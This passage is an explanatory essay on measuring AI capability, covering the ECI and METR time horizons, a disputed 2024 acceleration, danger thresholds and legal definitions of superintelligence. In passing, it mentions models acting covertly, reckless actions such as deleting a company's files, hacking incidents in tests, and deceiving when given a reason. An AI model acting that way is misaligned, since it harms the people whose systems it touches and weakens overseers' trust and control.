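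METR's tasks are also becoming too easy, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

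Lewis thinks a change in the tests could explain this. Testers released many new benchmarks at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. Suppose models steadily gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in mathematics. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and mathematics 20% will rise by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse those weights, it will rise by 13, although models are improving in each subject at the same rate as before.

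Some evidence supports this explanation. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive, because the ECI formula is meant to correct for differences in slope and may have done so properly.

METR's test also combines different kinds of tasks, with about a quarter of its score coming from very short tasks and most of the rest from longer ones. Progress seems to speed up just as models become able to complete the short ones. A long task may require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden acceleration once gains in the score come mainly from long tasks. If Lewis is right about both measures, their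 agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The most thorough defence of the acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch's analysts fitted eight kinds of trend to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. They used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so steady doubling didn't count as acceleration. For the ECI, the horizons and a combined mathematics index, the best predictions came from giving reasoning models their own trend, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models.

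The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Lewis thinks WeirdML supports his own explanation, since it is a single benchmark and doesn't join older tests to newer ones.

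Epoch AI's checks make it hard to attribute the acceleration in the scores to chance. They don't show whether the models or the tests caused it, because a change in the tests could produce an equally predictable trend. To find out, testers would need a varied set of tasks that stayed the same for years and was neither too hard for early models nor too easy for later ones. Epoch AI says such benchmarks are scarce. It also warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

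A similar dispute has begun over Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

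Even if an index's scores are right, the ratio between two gains depends on the scale. Suppose the index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, so the second gain is 1.9 times the first. If we double every score and add 50, the gains become 20 and 38, and the ratio stays the same. But if the second year's points are near the top of the scale, and each represents half as much ability as a first-year point, then the second gain equals only 9.5 first-year points, and progress slowed slightly.

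### The case for using the scales anyway

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, in the sense that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It doesn't claim that everything else we care about increases linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

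How "impressive" models seem is an unreliable reason to prefer the index, given how people reacted to GPT-5. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives a better one: the index uses more data, and more varied data, than METR's test. That should make it more reliable, but more data can't determine which curve to assume.

The strongest defence is that a scale can be useful for prediction even if its units are uneven. A thermometer with badly spaced marks can still show when water is about to freeze, as long as water always freezes at the same mark. Similarly, if a 5-point rise on the ECI keeps matching one doubling of the time horizon, we can use one to forecast the other without knowing whether either is linear in intelligence.

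In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the ECI score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to predict a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its tasks couldn't properly test the first forecast, but the second could clearly have turned out wrong.

The two scales also gave people very different impressions of Mythos. METR's graph showed a horizon of about 16 hours, which caused alarm online. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI. The two results may differ partly for a real reason, since METR tests mainly software and the ECI is broader. But even a model exactly on trend will look like a leap on a graph marked in hours.

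It is less clear how well the trends predict anything outside the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their own research. The length of real tasks that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. METR itself has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, so a trend may predict the next test result well but be a poor guide to how AI will perform in real work over the next year.

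### Money as a measure

Lewis concludes that economic measures are probably the least bad. If customers will pay £50 more a month for a new model, we know what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. We also understand why it would matter if unemployment doubled, while few people could say why they should care if the ECI reached 300.

Time horizons are a poor substitute for such measures. When horizons were about one hour, METR found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20%. By the time horizons had reached about five hours, it found, with many caveats, that AI sped them up by about 20%.

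METR has tried to measure AI's abilities directly in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six AI models had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300.

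Dollars have a true zero and equal units, but prices change for reasons unrelated to AI. If programmers' pay doubled, every useful AI system would look like better value without having improved. Revenue can also mislead. A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy combined in about three years.

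### Claims about pace that survive

Some claims about pace hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. If a free model matches the best model from a year earlier on one such scale, it does so on all of them, because the claim is only that the two are level. If free models used to be a year behind and are now six months behind, they are catching up, and we can measure that in months without a unit of intelligence.

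Claims that name the task and the date are also safe. "The time horizon on these software tasks used to double every seven months and now doubles every four" would be a meaningful claim about hours and months that better measurements could test. It becomes doubtful only when someone restates it as "AI is getting more intelligent nearly twice as fast."

We can also sometimes compare distances roughly. Lewis observes that the United States and North Korea differ much more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do, although democracy has no unit. Most people would say, with similar confidence, that AI advanced further from GPT-2 to GPT-5 than from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

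Larroulet Philippi's middle ground between ordinal and interval scales could make this more precise. Suppose we knew that no one-point gain on an index represented three or more times as much ability as any other one-point gain. If the index then began to rise four times as fast, progress must have sped up, whatever the true spacing. If it rose only 1.9 times as fast, we couldn't tell whether progress had sped up. Nobody has yet established such a limit for any index of AI.

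## Which safety claims a single scale can support

Arguments about AI safety often include a claim about how intelligent AI systems are. Some of these arguments require only a scale that ranks systems by intelligence, while others require one that also shows how much more intelligent one system is than another. Nearly all of them also depend on facts that no scale of intelligence can supply.

| Claim | What it needs from the scale | What else it needs |
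|---|---|---|
| "This model is weaker overall, so it is safe" | An order | Dangerous abilities that follow the same order |
| "AI has doubled the pace of AI progress" | Meaningful distances | Evidence that AI caused the change |
| "More intelligent systems behave less coherently" | An order | A separate measure of coherence |
| "This law applies above a certain level" | A cut-off | A way to tell, early enough, which systems are above it |

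### Weaker overall but better at hacking

Suppose a capability index is the average of a model's scores in five fields, and a regulator has already approved model S.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Writing | Science | Hacking | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| T | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 90 | 70 |

The index puts T level with S, but T is much better at breaking into computers. If T's developer made it 20 points worse at writing, its index would fall to 66. T would then score lower than a model the regulator had approved, but it could break into a hospital's network as easily as before.

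Real models can differ in this way too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives that model a score of 161.98 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and Claude Opus 5 a score of 160.73. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, since the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169. But Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the card.

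The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyberattacks partly because its training avoided relevant material. Anthropic's choice made the model less dangerous than its index score suggests. Another developer could make a modest model more dangerous than its score suggests by training it mainly on hacking.

An index can still help with a first check when the gap is large. Suppose hacking skill has a correlation of 0.73 with the index, which is typical of AI tests, and both follow bell curves. A model with an average index has about a 7% chance of being more than one standard deviation above average at hacking. If its index is two standard deviations below average, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. But this calculation doesn't apply to a model that someone has specialised for hacking.

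To conclude that T is as safe as S, the regulator would need to know that T is no better at anything an attacker needs, and that the same people will have access to both models, with the same safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model and therefore equally intelligent, but Fable 5.1 is public and has extra safeguards, while only approved users can get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

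When Anthropic released Opus 5, it argued partly from overall capability that the model had a very low alignment risk, which is the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It said that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to have a very low alignment risk, that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies, and that its ability to act covertly didn't weaken the case. The last two premises make this a much better argument than one from overall capability alone, because they are about the behaviour and abilities that could cause harm.

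The argument still depends on the earlier judgement of Fable 5. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its general assessment of alignment risk from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. This weakened the safety case for Opus 5, even if Opus 5 was still no more capable than Fable 5.

A model can also be riskier than its predecessors without being the most capable one available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. It rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

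Some dangers may shrink as models improve. A weak model might delete a company's files because it misunderstood an instruction that a better model would have understood. Anthropic saw fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1 than from some earlier models, although it attributes this partly to stronger controls on what the model could do.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

Developers can avoid some of these problems by setting a separate threshold for each danger. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

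Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of virology knowledge, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. But people who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

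Weaknesses in judgement and originality kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These qualities are harder to test with questions that have known answers. Someone who saw only the virology test results might have concluded that the model was far beyond human experts.

These thresholds are also about what people can do with a model's help. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, although the experts' teams scored slightly higher. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. CB-2 depends on how far a model narrows the gap between experts and other people, which a ranking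 of models can't show.

OpenAI also assesses dangers separately. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. That rating doesn't mean Astra is equally dangerous in biology, and neither of its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games could have shown how good it was at hacking.

Separate thresholds still require judgement. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution. Small differences between models can also depend on the test software. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version of the virology test (0.59 to 0.56), but lower on an updated version (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

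A score for a single field also has hidden weights. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. An attacker has to find a weakness in a system and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks test exploit writing, so a model could score highly even if it were poor at finding weaknesses. Such a model would be very useful to a criminal who already knew of a weakness, but less useful to one who didn't. Security teams worried about different attackers could therefore weight the benchmarks differently.

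### A twofold acceleration

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. To assess the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

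The replacement condition doesn't require a scale of intelligence, because Anthropic can check whether models do the work. In CoBench, one of the company's tests, a model is given Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they were on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Mythos 5.1 also did slightly worse than Opus 5, although it has a higher index and Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

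The acceleration condition does require meaningful distances between scores. Anthropic uses the slope of its capability index as one kind of evidence. It also uses internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, many of which it keeps secret.

The slope became important in April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) described the benchmark results of Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over its previous best model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its index over time, one up to a chosen earlier model and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up.

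In *Overview*, hugobowne reports that the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the lines met. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research rather than to AI, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. A high slope ratio alone therefore does not meet Anthropic's condition.

The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether Mythos Preview might be the start of a faster trend. It is hard to tell from one model, because a one-time jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's index has been rising by 1 point a month and its latest model scores 150. A discovery then adds 6 points once, and progress continues at 1 point a month.

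| Months after the model that scored 150 | New best score | Average gain per month | Ratio to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 158 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 164 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 24 | 180 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Two months after the earlier model, progress seems to be four times as fast as before. The ratio then falls towards 1 as more models come out. This is a good reason to require a sustained acceleration, but with that requirement the company may not recognise a real acceleration until months after it has begun.

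By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was probably a jump of this kind. Anthropic's later models were above the old trend line by a similar margin, so the line seemed to have moved up without becoming steeper. The Indian Express reported a later estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the confidence interval includes 2, so the index alone can't show whether progress has doubled. The estimate also covers the period when Mythos Preview came out, so part of the increase may come from a single jump.

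Even a ratio clearly above 2 would not show that AI was responsible. The company might have bought more chips, hired more researchers or had a good idea. And since the ratio depends on the spacing of the scale, a change in the benchmarks could raise it too.

AI could also have a large effect without making the line steeper. If research problems are getting harder, human researchers alone might have progressed at half their old pace. An AI system that doubled their output would only restore the old pace, and the slope ratio would be 1. Something like this may already be happening, since Anthropic thinks its use of AI has been a key factor in keeping progress at its current rate.

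To find out what AI contributed, the company would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. For example, it could give some teams access to a new model before others and compare how long similar projects take. That would measure the effect on those projects in weeks, without an index, but the company would still have to work out how much the projects contribute to overall progress.

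Two companies whose models have the same index could be at very different distances from automating their research, because automation also depends on which abilities improve. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found that it was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a contest to train a small language model quickly, where success is easy to measure. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR suspected that strength at tasks like the contest would not be enough to automate AI research or speed it up drastically, because much of the work offers less frequent and less objective feedback.

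### Whether capable models are safer

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They compared dozens of models' safety benchmark scores with the models' general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both.

A developer could therefore build a larger model, point to its better safety scores and claim progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". For example, a test might check whether a model repeats popular myths about health. A model that has learned more medicine will probably do better, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest.

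Such an improvement can still be real, because a patient is better off with a chatbot that gives the correct dose, whatever the reason. But it doesn't show that the model will behave well when it has a reason to deceive someone. Ren and colleagues want safety research to focus on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. That makes sense when deciding what extra research to fund, but a hospital choosing a chatbot should care about both kinds of improvement.

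The study's result depends on the definition of capability and the choice of safety tests. A safety test that consists mostly of difficult factual questions will almost inevitably correlate with a capability score based on similar questions. A test of whether a model knows how to make weapons would probably rate more capable models as less safe, because models that know more in general tend to know more about weapons. We therefore can't conclude from correlations like these that more capable models are safer overall. The models in the study are also old, and the relationship may have changed.

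Other researchers ask whether intelligence makes systems more or less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess", meaning that more intelligent agents tend to behave less consistently and undermine themselves more. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead imagine a machine that relentlessly pursues a single goal, such as making paperclips.

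Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and separately by how coherently they behaved. Respondents tended to judge the more intelligent ones less coherent. Because they used their own ideas of intelligence, they could compare an ant with a company without a test that applied to both. But according to Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends, so the answers may reflect the views of a fairly small circle.

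The meaning of "coherent" is also unclear. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the survey combined at least two ideas of coherence. An ant may seem coherent because it has few, easily seen goals. A person might pursue a dozen goals sensibly and still look inconsistent to someone who knows about only three of them. If respondents judged coherence this way, the survey results would partly reflect that intelligent behaviour is harder to explain.

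Even if intelligent agents are less coherent, they may not be less dangerous. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the argument seems to need the further premise that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. But people building a road can destroy an anthill by accident, however inconsistent their plans are. Jakub suggests looking at how much influence a system has over its surroundings, which seems more relevant to whether it can hurt us.

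Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) replaced the survey with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave AI models the same task repeatedly and divided the models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. If the right answer is 100 and a model always answers 90, its error is all bias. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average is correct and its error is all variance. The paper defines a model's "error-incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance.

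They found that for every task and leading model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment. They concluded that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence by itself, which is a much weaker claim than that intelligence makes agents incoherent.

Their definition also allows a model to become more incoherent while it improves in every respect, as in this invented example.

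| Model | Error from bias | Error from variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Larger | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The larger model's answers vary less than the smaller one's, but its incoherence is three times as high because its bias is lower by an even larger factor. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it is hardly ever wrong. It adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

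The share of a model's error that comes from variance can still help us decide how to correct its mistakes. If most of the error is variance, we can ask the model the same question ten times and average the answers. Averaging won't help if most of the error is bias, because all ten answers will be wrong in the same way. But this share doesn't measure how often a model fails or how much damage it does, so we can't use it to judge whether a more intelligent model would be safer.

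Each of these studies measured intelligence differently. Ren and colleagues used test scores, the survey used people's opinions, and Hägele and colleagues used model size in the part of their work on larger models. These measures may often rank two language models in the same order, but they don't have to, and only people's opinions can place an ant on the same scale as a language model. "Safety falls as intelligence rises" is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies how to measure both safety and intelligence.

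### What the law can count

Legislators need a cut-off that officials can apply to systems nobody has built yet. The European Union's AI Act sets its cut-off at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

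The number of operations used in training is on a ratio scale. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a regulator can check it without deciding how much each ability should count. With a rule based on this number, everyone is held to the same standard and has some warning of when it will apply.

A number that is easy to check, such as the number of operations used in training, may be a poor measure of danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a small model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a large one trained to write fiction. A model can also become more effective after training, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness.

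The AI Act allows for some of these problems. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk even though it is over the threshold, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. The threshold therefore helps regulators choose which models to examine first, and it can be useful for that even if it is a poor measure of intelligence.

The United States plans to use a test of ability instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June to protect computer systems against AI-related risks. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under a voluntary scheme, government agencies will develop a secret benchmark to decide which systems count as "frontier models". The National Security Agency will run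 the test, and companies can ask in advance whether a model in development is likely to qualify.

A benchmark could catch a small but dangerous model that a computation threshold would miss. Keeping the questions secret would also make it harder for companies to train their models on them, but outsiders then can't see which abilities the benchmark covers or how it weights them. If it concentrates on hacking, for example, it might overlook a model that is dangerous only in biology. Officials also can't run the benchmark until there is a model to test, whereas they can apply a computation threshold to a training plan.

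Definitions of superintelligence are harder to apply. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". People who disagree about weights could all accept this definition, as they could Good's and Bostrom's.

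The definition clearly describes what the signatories fear, but it is a difficult trigger for a law. Officials couldn't be sure that a system met it until the system existed, which is too late for a ban on development. To enforce the ban, they would need an earlier sign, such as the amount of computation a company planned to use. A system could also cause a catastrophe through hacking alone without coming close to meeting the definition.

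US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill covers systems whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, and separately defines artificial superintelligence. One of the conditions in that definition is that the AI can match or exceed human performance in most domains, which is a much lower standard than beating everyone at nearly everything.

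The White House sets the lowest standard. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term means the same as the old one for now, except where the law provides otherwise. The existing legal definition, which *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* quotes, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set.

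| Rule or definition | Would it cover a spam filter? | Would it cover a system that equals people at most mental tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU computation threshold | No | Only if its training took enough computation |
| 2025 statement on superintelligence | No | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's definition | No | Yes, if it met the other conditions |
| White House order | Yes | Yes |

A spam filter predicts which messages are unwanted and decides where to put them, so the US government would now call it super intelligence. The new name doesn't mean the filter has become more capable. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said he chose "super" because it was the best and simplest word. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's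 poor public image. Trump has since said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, although it isn't clear how.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the term "super intelligence" appears only in the accord's title. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop the models from hacking into systems. They also promise internal checks, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board.

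These promises name the dangers directly, so no one has to decide whether a model is superintelligent to keep them. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't specify a single testing method. Two companies could both keep their promise to monitor cyber risks and still disagree about which results should stop a release.

The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Arnold & Porter points out that only Congress can change the definition in existing laws, and that a new definition could change which products those laws cover. If Congress replaced the current definition with something like the one in the 2025 statement, laws that now apply to spam filters might not apply to any existing system.
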